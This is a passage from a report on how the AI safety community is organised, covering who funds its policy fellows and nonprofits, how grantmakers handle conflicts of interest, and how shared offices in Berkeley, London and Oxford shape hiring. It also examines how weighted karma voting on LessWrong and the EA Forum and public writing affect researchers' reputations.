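In 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen fellows. Three worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader. Another had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Others were at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

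A fellow who drafts a bill or explains AI to a senator can influence which risks the senator worries about. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was paying the fellows.

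Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies, test applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or steer fellows towards particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. Both pointed out that other organisations pay for similar fellows. But a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

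Politico's evidence is mostly about access. Two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI, and the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Even if the fellow was, offices already planning AI laws are the most likely to want an AI specialist, so the office's interest may have come before the fellow.

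Critics also suspected that the network served the labs, because licensing might protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing, saying it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy's spokesman argued that such rules would burden the largest companies most, though many experts disagreed.

### Donors who work at Anthropic

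Anthropic's rising value is creating a newer tie, between the company and the nonprofits its staff support. Besides the co-founders' pledge and the shares employees will soon be free to donate, the company promised in October 2026 to put 5 per cent of its shares into its own fund. The fund will make grants and may help people who lose work to AI.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* summarises a March 2026 essay from an effective altruist forum, which argues that donations from Anthropic employees could unintentionally weaken oversight of the company. Employees share friends, colleagues, donation advisers and a financial interest in Anthropic's success, so they are likely to support similar organisations. They would give more to groups whose research fits Anthropic's plans and less to groups that want it to slow down. Nonprofits that depend on the money might then avoid findings that could upset their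 donors, even if every donor gave sincerely.

The essay's author concedes that this is a prediction to be tested, and that it needs employees to agree broadly but not completely. Thousands of people with different opinions work at Anthropic, and some may well fund its critics. The author offered three signs to look for within five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
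- Groups that recommend binding limits on AI developers grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry.

The author would admit to being wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

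The 40 per cent mark may be easy to reach. If other philanthropists keep giving $1.85 billion a year, the amount Manifund expects for 2026, Anthropic's staff would need to give about $1.2 billion a year, or 1.1 per cent of the estimated $112 billion value of the co-founders' pledge. Reaching the mark would show only that Anthropic's staff had become rich and generous. The share may also be hard to measure, because money that employees give through Coefficient Giving or another adviser could appear under the adviser's name.

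Slower growth among groups that want binding limits would be more informative, but donors might pass them over for other reasons, such as doubts about lobbying. Similar giving could also come from views employees held before they joined, since many chose Anthropic because they already worried about AI risk and might have supported the same nonprofits from any job. A better test would check whether donations from Anthropic staff to a nonprofit fell after it criticised the company, compared with donations to similar nonprofits that had not.

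SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher also advises it on its ratings method. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI ranks Anthropic first but has cut the company's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. The cuts are evidence against simple favouritism, but they can't show whether an evaluator without these ties would have scored Anthropic lower still or ranked another company first.

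### Disclosure and recusal

Funders deal with conflicts of interest mainly by disclosing them to colleagues. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, all grant investigators keep a list of relationships that might affect their work, including relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as disclosing the conflict to the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or asking the investigator to recuse themselves. The choice depends partly on whether anyone else could reasonably review the grant. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

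The current policy also discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the organisation. A 2025 summary of Open Philanthropy's rules did not include this guidance. The funder now discourages seats like the one Karnofsky held on OpenAI's board, although it allows exceptions and suggests that staff attend board meetings as observers instead.

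These rules cover current staff. They don't bind a former leader who has moved to a lab, but they do apply to former colleagues who are still his close friends and who assess grants that could affect his new employer. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* overstated the case when it claimed that no mechanism guards against such influence, but outsiders can't see how well the rules work because the lists are private.

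Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, the organization stopped publishing relationships by default and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. Readers therefore can't tell whether a relationship exists when a grant page doesn't mention one, and counts of overlapping roles based on these pages will be too low.

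In *Request for Feedback*, a draft of its conflict-of-interest policy, the Long-Term Future Fund expected to make many grants to people its managers already knew. It therefore proposed that few conflicts would block a grant, and that managers would compensate by publishing the relevant ones. A manager in a romantic relationship with an applicant would still have to step aside. Another grantmaker wrote on the forum that they had at first withdrawn over even small conflicts, then relaxed. They still always withdrew for romantic partners, very probably for employers and housemates, and probably for close friends, but otherwise only disclosed the tie.

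Grantmakers usually defend these looser rules by saying that the field has few experts. Open Philanthropy argued that refusing every grant with a personal connection would rule out some of its best opportunities. Recusal can also remove the reviewer who knows most about a project, and it can cost the applicant money, as Mowshowitz believed his own recusal did. The argument about scarce experts was strongest when almost nobody outside a small circle worked on AI safety. It supports letting people with ties give advice, but it doesn't justify keeping those ties private.

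Anthropic's Trust suggests that overlap is easier to avoid in some jobs than in others. Within three years the Trust replaced most of its founding members with people who had built their reputations elsewhere, and it may have lost expertise as a result. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An economist or an astrophysicist can judge whether a board is doing its job but may need help judging whether a model is safe, and the people best able to help often work at the labs or have friends who do.

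## Living and working near Berkeley, San Francisco, London and Oxford

Many of the people who fund AI safety or work in it live in or near Berkeley, San Francisco, London and Oxford. Berkeley and San Francisco are 13 miles apart, and Transformer described funders and researchers living and working in "the same handful of buildings". People who share an office, a lunch table or a house can learn a good deal about one another even if they work for different organisations.

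Suppose a researcher called Farah has a desk in one of these buildings. She may hear at lunch that a nonprofit is about to hire, before it has advertised the job. Someone who works there may ask her to help with a broken experiment, and the afternoon they spend on it serves as an informal trial, though neither planned one. When his manager asks whether anyone knows Farah, he can vouch for her from experience. An equally able researcher in Nairobi or Warsaw would have to rely on her published work and an application form.

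In the earlier hiring example, a suitable applicant known to the employer's trusted contacts had a 48 per cent chance of getting the job, and an equally able stranger had none. Suppose those contacts know 80 per cent of the suitable applicants who live nearby and 20 per cent of those who live elsewhere. A suitable applicant then has about a 38 per cent chance of being hired if she lives nearby and about a 10 per cent chance if she doesn't. These percentages are invented, but they show how distance can matter even when an employer never asks where anyone lives.

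### Shared offices in the Bay Area and London

Constellation, a nonprofit research centre in Berkeley, hosts more than 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations, according to its job advert *Program Coordinator (UX)*. It offers ongoing access to established people and organisations "in our network" (*Programs*), so a long-term desk there depends partly on reputation. Others come first as fellows or visitors. The visiting fellowship is for people who already work full-time on AI safety, and Constellation invites recommendations by email (*Visiting Fellowship*). An earlier call for applicants described the ideal visitor as someone with funding and either a mentor or enough experience to work mostly alone, and such a person has usually already convinced at least one gatekeeper, such as a funder.

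One former visiting fellow at Constellation wrote that without the fellowship they probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley or got a job at Redwood Research, at least not within a year. Constellation chose which testimonials to publish, so this one doesn't show how often a visit leads to a job, but the centre does list "placing talent in high-impact roles" among its strategies. Its interim chief executive used to work at Coefficient Giving, and other staff came from MATS and the UK AI Security Institute. One of its teams supports the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run. Visitors who impress the staff are therefore impressing people with contacts at a funder, a training programme, a government institute and two labs.

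FAR.AI runs a smaller shared office in downtown Berkeley called FAR.Labs, where more than 40 people work, according to its job advert *Co-working Space Manager*. Individuals and organisations can apply directly, and FAR.Labs charges enough for longer memberships to cover its running costs. Good Ventures lists a three-year grant of $1.7 million for the office. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant after earlier support in 2023.

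A stranger can get a desk from FAR.AI more easily than a grant. FAR.AI distributes $12 million from Coefficient Giving to researchers, but according to its *Programs*, it can evaluate only a limited number of people and so considers only those nominated by experts with strong track records. It plans to open public calls. Until then, a visit to FAR.Labs may help an unknown researcher meet someone who could nominate her.

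Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is mainly a venue for conferences and retreats. Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, converted it from an old inn and owns it through a subsidiary. *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a study of whether Washington could have a similar venue, says that Lighthaven can comfortably hold conferences of about 500 people. Event organisers usually decide whom to admit, but Lighthaven influences which events take place by charging some organisers nothing and giving others a discount. A philanthropist lent $20 million for the property at 5 per cent, so the interest costs $1 million a year. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, about $500,000 of donations went into the venue in one year, when it hosted more than 35 programmes and large events.

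Across the bay in San Francisco, a shared office called Mox gives free guest days to members of partner organisations, including Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mox also invites AI safety researchers from other cities to get in touch, but independent researchers who live locally can't get free days through an employer's reputation.

*Lighthaven DC* reports that Mox and similar offices in Washington and New York need grants or donations to stay open, and its writer believed the same of Constellation. Members leave when their project fails or outgrows the space, or when they join a larger organisation. The office then has to find new members who suit it, which is difficult without a steady supply of newcomers.

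In London, the main shared office is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023 and is now a registered charity. LISA lists Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and BlueDot Impact as residents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, was on the advisory board named in LISA's introductory announcement. An organisation can become a member and book desks or private offices for its staff, or run training programmes there, so many people get access through an employer or a programme. LASR Labs, a research programme based full-time at LISA, reports that many of its alumni have continued working with their supervisors.

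LISA's *Membership overview* lets it withdraw anyone's membership "in its complete discretion", including that of a single employee of a member organisation. Shared offices often have such rules, which let staff act quickly if someone makes others unsafe. But a person who loses access to LISA loses touch with several possible employers at once, even if only one of them had a complaint.

### Oxford before and after the Future of Humanity Institute

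The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides him. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled whiteboards that served as the group's "shared brains". At a conference there in January 2011, the institute circulated an early draft of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. A group blog that the institute helped start in 2006 later gave rise to LessWrong, one of the field's online forums.

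The institute moved in 2021 to Trajan House, an office building in central Oxford. The university leased about half of it for the institute and the Global Priorities Institute, according to the University of Oxford's *Trajan House*. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports effective altruism groups and conferences, leased the other half. University researchers therefore worked in the same building as staff of a movement that shared many of their concerns.

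Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had already stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from hiring or raising money when it decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024 and blamed "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute, also described friction between it and the faculty. Outside academics sat on the panels that appointed some of the institute's researchers, so it had to hire people whose work those academics would recognise.

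The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has run Trajan House since August 2025, so members of the effective altruism movement now decide who works there. Its main tenants are CEA and Forethought, a research group. CEA's *Trajan House current goals and updates* says there is room for three to five more organisations. Organisations can ask about a private office, and individuals can apply for a desk through an online form. People from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic also use the building. The cafeteria serves lunch every day, so a researcher who wants a grant may eat with someone who works for a possible funder.

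Hubs can also be expensive mistakes. In 2022 the charity that first ran Trajan House bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, with £17 million from Coefficient Giving. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that the charity had since sold the house at a large loss.

### What research on proximity shows

People who work near one another often have similar interests, so a high rate of collaboration among neighbours doesn't prove that proximity caused it. Kevin Boudreau, Tom Brady and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned Harvard Medical School researchers who were interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions for sharing information about their work, then checked who applied for grants together.

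Pairs of researchers who had been in the same session applied together 0.28 per cent of the time, compared with 0.16 per cent for other pairs, an increase of 75 per cent. A session of 30 people contains 435 pairs, so on these figures it would produce about 1.2 joint applications instead of 0.7. The effect was larger for people in the same speciality. The 90-minute sessions made a difference even though all of these researchers already worked at or around one medical school and could easily have looked one another up.

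In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), Christian Catalini studied laboratories that had to move while workers removed asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris. The constraints of the building work, more than the scientists' wishes, determined which scientists ended up near each other. He estimated that putting two laboratories together made them about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Most of the effect came from pairs that would otherwise have found it hard to discover each other. Laboratories that had been neighbors did not collaborate less after they separated.

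Catalini also found that neighbouring laboratories became more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, while separated ones became less alike. If the same happens in AI safety, shared offices may make researchers think alike as well as help them collaborate. Transformer reported that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) "misguided". He attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them. Proximity could help spread such views, but so could grants and job adverts.

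Both studies concern biomedical or university laboratories, and neither measured jobs or reputations. People in AI safety also talk online far more than most of these scientists did. They read one another's posts and drafts, so they may need less help finding out who works on what. A desk in Berkeley may add little for someone well known online. It should help newcomers more, since others would otherwise struggle to find them. The Paris result also suggests that people can meet in person first and then work apart, in which case a visit of a few weeks would bring much of the benefit of a permanent move.

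Online contact is better at maintaining relationships than at creating new ones. In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers* (2022), Longqi Yang, David Holtz and colleagues analysed the messages, calls and meetings of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States during the first half of 2020. The shift to remote work made their networks more static, with fewer links between different parts of the company. The effect may be weaker in AI safety, which has public forums that Microsoft's teams lacked.

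### When colleagues are also friends, partners and housemates

According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a Bay Area AI safety researcher without close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. Some people in effective altruist and rationalist circles live with, date and socialise online with only one another. This is a journalist's description, not a survey, and the newest recruits may live differently. Academics also tend to date each other, and they call the difficulty couples face in finding two jobs at the same university the "two-body problem". AI safety has far fewer employers than academia, so couples in the field are more likely to depend on the same few funders.

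Some people also live in group houses with other adults from the same community, and these houses can double as venues. *Lighthaven DC* describes Workshop House in Washington, which has hosted talks and gatherings. Its residents found frequent rentals disruptive, so they now mostly limit outside use to groups that share their interests and those of their community. Several residents may have to agree before an event can be held there. A resident's opinion of someone can therefore affect whether she can hold a talk at a group house as well as whether she can live there.

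Suppose Farah works for a nonprofit that rents desks at a shared office, and she lives with two colleagues. If the nonprofit dismisses her, she also loses her desk and her lunches with the people who used to tell her about vacancies. Her housemates still work for the manager who dismissed her, and they may not want to hear her side every evening. If she moves out, she has lost her job, her home and much of her social life within a few months, though only one person made a decision against her. A fellow whose programme pays for housing may lose it as soon as the programme ends.

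The same closeness can help someone who loses a job. If Farah loses hers because a grant ran out, her friends know it wasn't her fault, and some of them work for organisations that are hiring. She may find work faster than someone in a city with one AI safety employer. The danger is greater if she loses the job over a quarrel or an accusation, because her friends then have to decide whom to believe, and the people she would ask for a referral know the other person involved.

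### Who can move to a hub

These are the main ways for individuals to spend time in the shared offices without a long-term desk:

| Route | Who it is for | Time in person | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation visiting fellowship | People working full-time on AI safety | 3 to 6 months, usually 3 or more days a week | Desk, meals, housing and travel, but no pay |
| Astra Fellowship at Constellation | Emerging researchers | 5 months | $8,400 a month and money for computing |
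| FAR.Labs visit | People working on trustworthy and secure AI | Up to 4 weeks | Free workspace |
| LISA visiting membership | People who mainly work elsewhere | Occasional days | Shared space, bookable desks and an online chat group |
| Trajan House | People who live nearby or are visiting | Days, weeks or longer | Desk and daily lunch |
| Mox guest programme | Members of partner organisations | 2 days a month | Free access |

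The Astra terms come from *Astra Fellowship*, a listing on effective altruism's main website. Astra's stipend lets someone without savings come. The visiting fellowship has no stipend, though Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help applicants find funding. FAR.Labs and Trajan House don't advertise help with rent, so a visitor who keeps a home elsewhere may have to pay for two homes.

Parents and people who look after relatives may be unable to leave home for three months even if someone else pays. They also miss more of the conversations that make a hub useful, because many happen over dinner or at evening events. Constellation lets visiting fellows choose their hours, has no compulsory activities and accepts late arrivals or early departures, but it doesn't allow remote participation.

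Foreign researchers who want to stay in the United States need a visa. Constellation gives its visiting fellows guidance on applying, but a small nonprofit may not have the money or staff to sponsor a permanent employee. In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment to new applications for H-1B visas, the usual work visa for skilled staff, when the worker was outside the United States. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. Someone who loses an H-1B job may lose their housing too, and usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

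Grants for building effective altruist groups also seem to have favoured people with ties to the hubs. *Which Community Building Projects Get Funded?*, an older analysis by AnonymousEAForumAccount, examined three programmes from the late 2010s. Just over half the money went to people or projects closely connected to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85 per cent went to Europe, although the movement's members and local groups were much more spread out. The writer blamed application processes that limited which projects the grantmakers considered.

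The writer had applied unsuccessfully for such funding and stood to gain from changes. They also counted grants by the recipient's past ties, so money for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard counted towards the total for Oxford, Cambridge and London. This overstates how much money people spent in those cities, but it is a sensible way to measure whom the grantmakers were likely to know. The analysis doesn't include a full record of rejected applicants, so it can't show whether the grantmakers preferred people from nearby or whether more of those people applied. These programmes also didn't fund AI safety research, where the pattern may differ.

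### Work outside the main hubs

It has become easier to start in AI safety from outside these cities. BlueDot's online courses and SPAR's remote projects let beginners learn the subject and find a mentor without moving. Researchers who win grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project can work at their own universities. FAR.AI planned to expand its workshops from two to three a year and hold some in Asia and the Global South, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

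New hubs are also growing in Washington and New York. *Lighthaven DC* counted eight or more public events in a typical week among Washington's effective altruists and rationalists, and estimated that their community spends over $50,000 a month on shared offices and event space. Many of them work in policy, so they meet congressional staff and officials whom a researcher in Berkeley would rarely see. New York has a shared office called Collider. Someone who moves to either city can build a reputation there but may still be unknown to the funders and labs in California.

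Governments create jobs in their capitals, and they usually have to advertise them and follow published hiring rules. This gives people without friends in the field another way in, although nationality and security checks exclude some of them. The UK institute has made London a bigger centre for the field. But in May 2024 the British government announced that the institute would also open an office in San Francisco to recruit there and work more closely with the labs.

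## Forum karma and public writing as evidence of ability

Someone who can't move to Berkeley or London can still become known by writing. Much of the field's informal work appears on three linked websites. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum, and the Centre for Effective Altruism runs the EA Forum. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. A grantmaker who has never met a writer can therefore see the work and what other readers thought of it.

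### How votes and karma work

LessWrong's moderators ask people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The EA Forum used to ask voters how much they liked something overall. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, it now asks "Is this a valuable contribution?"

A user's own karma is the sum of the scores on everything they have written, and it makes their votes count for more. One click casts an ordinary vote, and holding the button down casts a strong one. The points are the same in LessWrong's *Vote strength* and the EA Forum's *Vote strength*:

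| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The last rows hardly matter on the EA Forum, where nobody had 25,000 karma when users discussed the weights in *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*. The forum's developers began moving it to new software in June 2026, according to *EA Forum Update* (2026), so its rules may change.

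If six newcomers with 50 karma each upvote a comment and two users with 10,000 karma each strongly downvote it, the newcomers add 6 points and the other two subtract 18. The comment scores −12, although three in four voters upvoted it. If all six newcomers had cast strong votes, they would have added 12 points and the score would still be −6. The site collapses comments with low enough scores, so readers have to click to see them.

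Karma scores from different years are hard to compare. *Getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* includes a user's recollection that every vote on the EA Forum was worth one point until late 2018, and that nobody re-weighted the old votes. A 2017 post with 13 points therefore probably pleased at least 13 people, whereas today two people with 2,500 and 1,000 karma can together give a post 13 points.

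Since 2022 readers of both sites have also been able to vote on whether they agree with a comment. These votes don't change its karma or its position, so a reader can reward a good argument and still reject its conclusion. *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, an analysis from the first year, found a strong relationship between the two scores on the EA Forum. Comments that more people read collect more votes of both kinds, so this may not mean that people upvote whatever they agree with. One reader noticed that the comments with the most agreement all defended someone or something against criticism, mostly the movement's leaders or their decisions. Another pointed out that agreement votes also counted for more when the voter had more karma, so a high agreement score might come from a few senior users. The forum's developers later ended strong agreement votes on new posts, according to *Forum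 feature update*.

### How a few people decide what others see

LessWrong ranks recent posts by karma and age, using the same type of formula as Hacker News, a technology forum. The best-known version subtracts 1 from a post's points and divides by (age in hours + 2)^1.8. A post with 5 points after one hour would rank about level with one with 50 points after ten hours. LessWrong's developers can choose other constants, but any formula of this kind gives the first few votes a large effect on a post's rank.

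Established writers also get a head start. According to one user, LessWrong gives each new post its author's own strong upvote by default, so a post by someone with 10,000 karma starts at 9 points and a newcomer's starts at 1. The newcomer needs eight ordinary votes from other newcomers to catch up.

Users disagree about whether weighting votes by karma is a good system. One long-standing user recalled that LessWrong's weights were partly meant to stop a rush of new members from swamping the site's culture. In the EA Forum discussion *Vote power should scale with karma*, a defender said that weighted votes help make moderation manageable, and that he usually agreed when other users pushed a post below zero. He saw karma as an imperfect but useful sign of good judgement. A critic replied that people earn karma by commenting often in the forum's usual tone, so extra voting power reinforces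 that tone. The critic added that volunteers moderate a Reddit forum about Excel that is about three times as active. Another user answered that the EA Forum faces sudden crises, such as the collapse of FTX, that an Excel forum probably never does.

*Revisiting the karma system* objects that the users with the most karma are usually the most active, and so probably the most committed to the movement. Their opinions would get more attention even if all votes counted equally, and giving their votes more weight adds to that attention. However, willingness to use strong votes can matter as much as karma. A user with 100 karma who always casts strong votes adds 3 points each time, while a user with 10,000 karma who votes normally adds 2.

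One proposal was to count at most half of the votes on each side as strong. In the example above, the two downvotes would then subtract 11 points instead of 18, which would still leave the comment at −5. The comment would stay visible under a rule that hid comments only when most voters downvoted them.

Staff also choose what people see. LessWrong's moderators pick about three posts a week to email to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025. Over half of subscribers typically open the email, so a chosen post can reach more than 15,000 people. The EA Forum has tried a homepage on which staff highlight the posts they think will have the most impact (*The featured page*). Its staff were also concerned that the ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the effective altruism movement itself, although such posts earned less than a third of the year's karma. More people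 have opinions about the movement than about a new method for testing models, for example. The EA Forum's front page now gives posts about the movement less weight by default (*Follow and filter topics*).

Karma also gives writers some control over their critics. On LessWrong, users with more than 50 karma can delete comments on their personal posts and ban people from commenting there. With more than 2,000 they can do the same on their front-page posts.

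### Membership of the Alignment Forum

Only members of the Alignment Forum can post there without review, and they can also promote other people's work from LessWrong. The forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* lists 50 to 100 members in 2021, from organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy and their collaborators. That was roughly the size Price considered the limit for an invisible college.

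Working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify for Alignment Forum membership. Staff usually offer it only after several existing members are excited to see someone's work. They keep the bar high because members choose what others read, and they want only people whom existing members trust to have that power. The recommended way to join is to post good alignment research on LessWrong, where staff look for people whose work members repeatedly promote, so newcomers don't need an introduction. Staff accept that they will miss some good work because they want researchers to be able to trust everything on the forum.

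In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a researcher described being refused membership after a long and opaque process. The researcher had just co-written a summary of 70 interpretability papers, which appeared on the forum, but could not reply to comments on it there. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly, and if members promote a post, its author can take part in the discussion. The forum still doesn't publish a standard that applicants could use to judge how close they are to membership.

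The AI Alignment Forum has its own karma, separate from LessWrong's, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*. LessWrong shows both scores on posts that appear on both sites, so a hiring manager can see how both the smaller group and the general readership rated a post.

### What experiments on voting show

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how popularity leads to more popularity. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others into eight groups and also showed them how many people in their own group had already downloaded each song.

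When people could see download counts, the gap between popular and unpopular songs widened, and different groups produced different hits. The songs that visitors liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song that ranked 26th without counts came first in one group and 40th in another. The effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of randomly.

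In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to upvote these comments than untreated ones, and the comments' final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. When comments started with a random downvote instead, other readers corrected it. The extra upvote had a clear effect on comments about politics and business but not on those about economics or information technology. Technical posts about AI may therefore be less vulnerable to this effect than arguments about strategy or the community.

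These results suggest that the default strong upvote could raise a well-known writer's final score by more than the points it adds. Neither experiment used long research posts or votes with different weights, so they can't show by how much.

LessWrong and the EA Forum show scores from the start. Hiding them would stop readers from copying one another's votes, the effect Muchnik and colleagues measured. But early votes would still affect which posts people saw if the forum kept sorting by the hidden scores, as Hacker News does with comments. A forum could also wait a day before showing scores or sorting by them, which would make the first votes more independent but leave readers to sift through more bad posts.

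LessWrong users judge posts a second time each December, when they review those from the previous calendar year and vote on the best. By then, some claims have held up poorly, but the original scores are still visible. GreaterWrong, another site for reading the same posts, has a mode that hides both scores and authors' names.

### From a post to a grant, prize or job

A gatekeeper may read a post before its author has applied for anything. The author can also link to it in an application to show more of her reasoning than a short form allows. A reader may write to her about it and later introduce her to an employer.

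The Alignment Forum's staff have said that they look for people through their forum activity. LessWrong's moderators have written that anyone who wants to join them should take part on the site consistently and well, although the moderators weren't recruiting at the time.

In July 2023 the founders of Timaeus published their research plan on LessWrong. Manifund's regrantors first funded the group a month later, though they could also have heard of the plan in other ways. Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI progress, on LessWrong in August 2021. He joined OpenAI the following year and later founded the AI Futures Project, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund backed in 2025. He was already a researcher in the field, so the post may not have got him the job. But it gave later funders a dated forecast to compare with events, which few applicants can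 offer.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus routinely compare forecasts with results. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 40 per cent scores 0.36. The score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster, so an unknown person can beat an expert. But many important questions about AI take years to settle.

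Prizes can reward writing more quickly, including writing that disagrees with the funder. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave six of them a total of $225,000. One winner argued that AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their makers by default. Another argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI systems will suddenly escape human control as they become more capable. Both essays had appeared on the forums and expressed less worry about AI risk than many people in the field have.

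All of these cases ended well, which is why people know about them. Nobody seems to have counted the people who posted for years and received no offers.

### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examine how such activities fit together. They argue that several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, have become one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

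Ahmed and colleagues identified four activities that hold the AI safety community together: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Each helps to bring people in and produces claims that others in the community build on. The researchers give the hypothetical example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads online debates about AI and chooses a career to reduce the risks. She takes a job building language models and keeps reading safety research on the forums that persuaded her to enter the field. Her colleagues may have entered it the same way. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims, because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

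The study uses an imagined student to describe a route into the field, and this example doesn't show how many people follow that route. Treating the field as one community may also make it look more united than it is, since people argue fiercely on the forums and the 2023 contest paid some of them for disagreeing.

A link to the paper on LessWrong received three comments, none about whether its argument was right. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify its main point. The person who shared the link replied that they hadn't written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting. The lack of discussion is weak evidence of insularity, because many links on the site get little response. Outside the forums, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* drew on the study to describe the culture behind much AI research and policymaking.

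### Academic venues and X

Forum posts matter more in AI safety than in most sciences because many of its researchers skip academic journals and conferences. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer later reported on, Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities usually gave him for not publishing: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. The first reason makes sense only for someone with good contacts. A newcomer who doesn't publish loses a chance to be noticed by people they don't already know.

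Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. The Alignment Forum's staff argue that a forum can publish work immediately and let many readers rate it, much as peer reviewers would.

A good reputation on LessWrong may not help in a university. Krueger wrote that some claims people make there lead established academics to see its users as overconfident beginners. An applicant for a university job may therefore do better with one conference paper than with several popular forum posts.

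X, formerly Twitter, reaches both groups. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big conference papers there before the conference. He said researchers have less incentive to publish at conferences if their standing depends mostly on "how many Twitter likes you get". In *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024), Iain Weissburg and colleagues found that papers shared by two popular accounts had two to three times as many citations at the median as similar papers the accounts hadn't shared. The two people behind the accounts may be good at spotting important papers, and matching on a paper's visible features can't rule that out. Every like on X counts the same, but an account with many followers can show a paper to far more readers.

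### Who benefits from public writing

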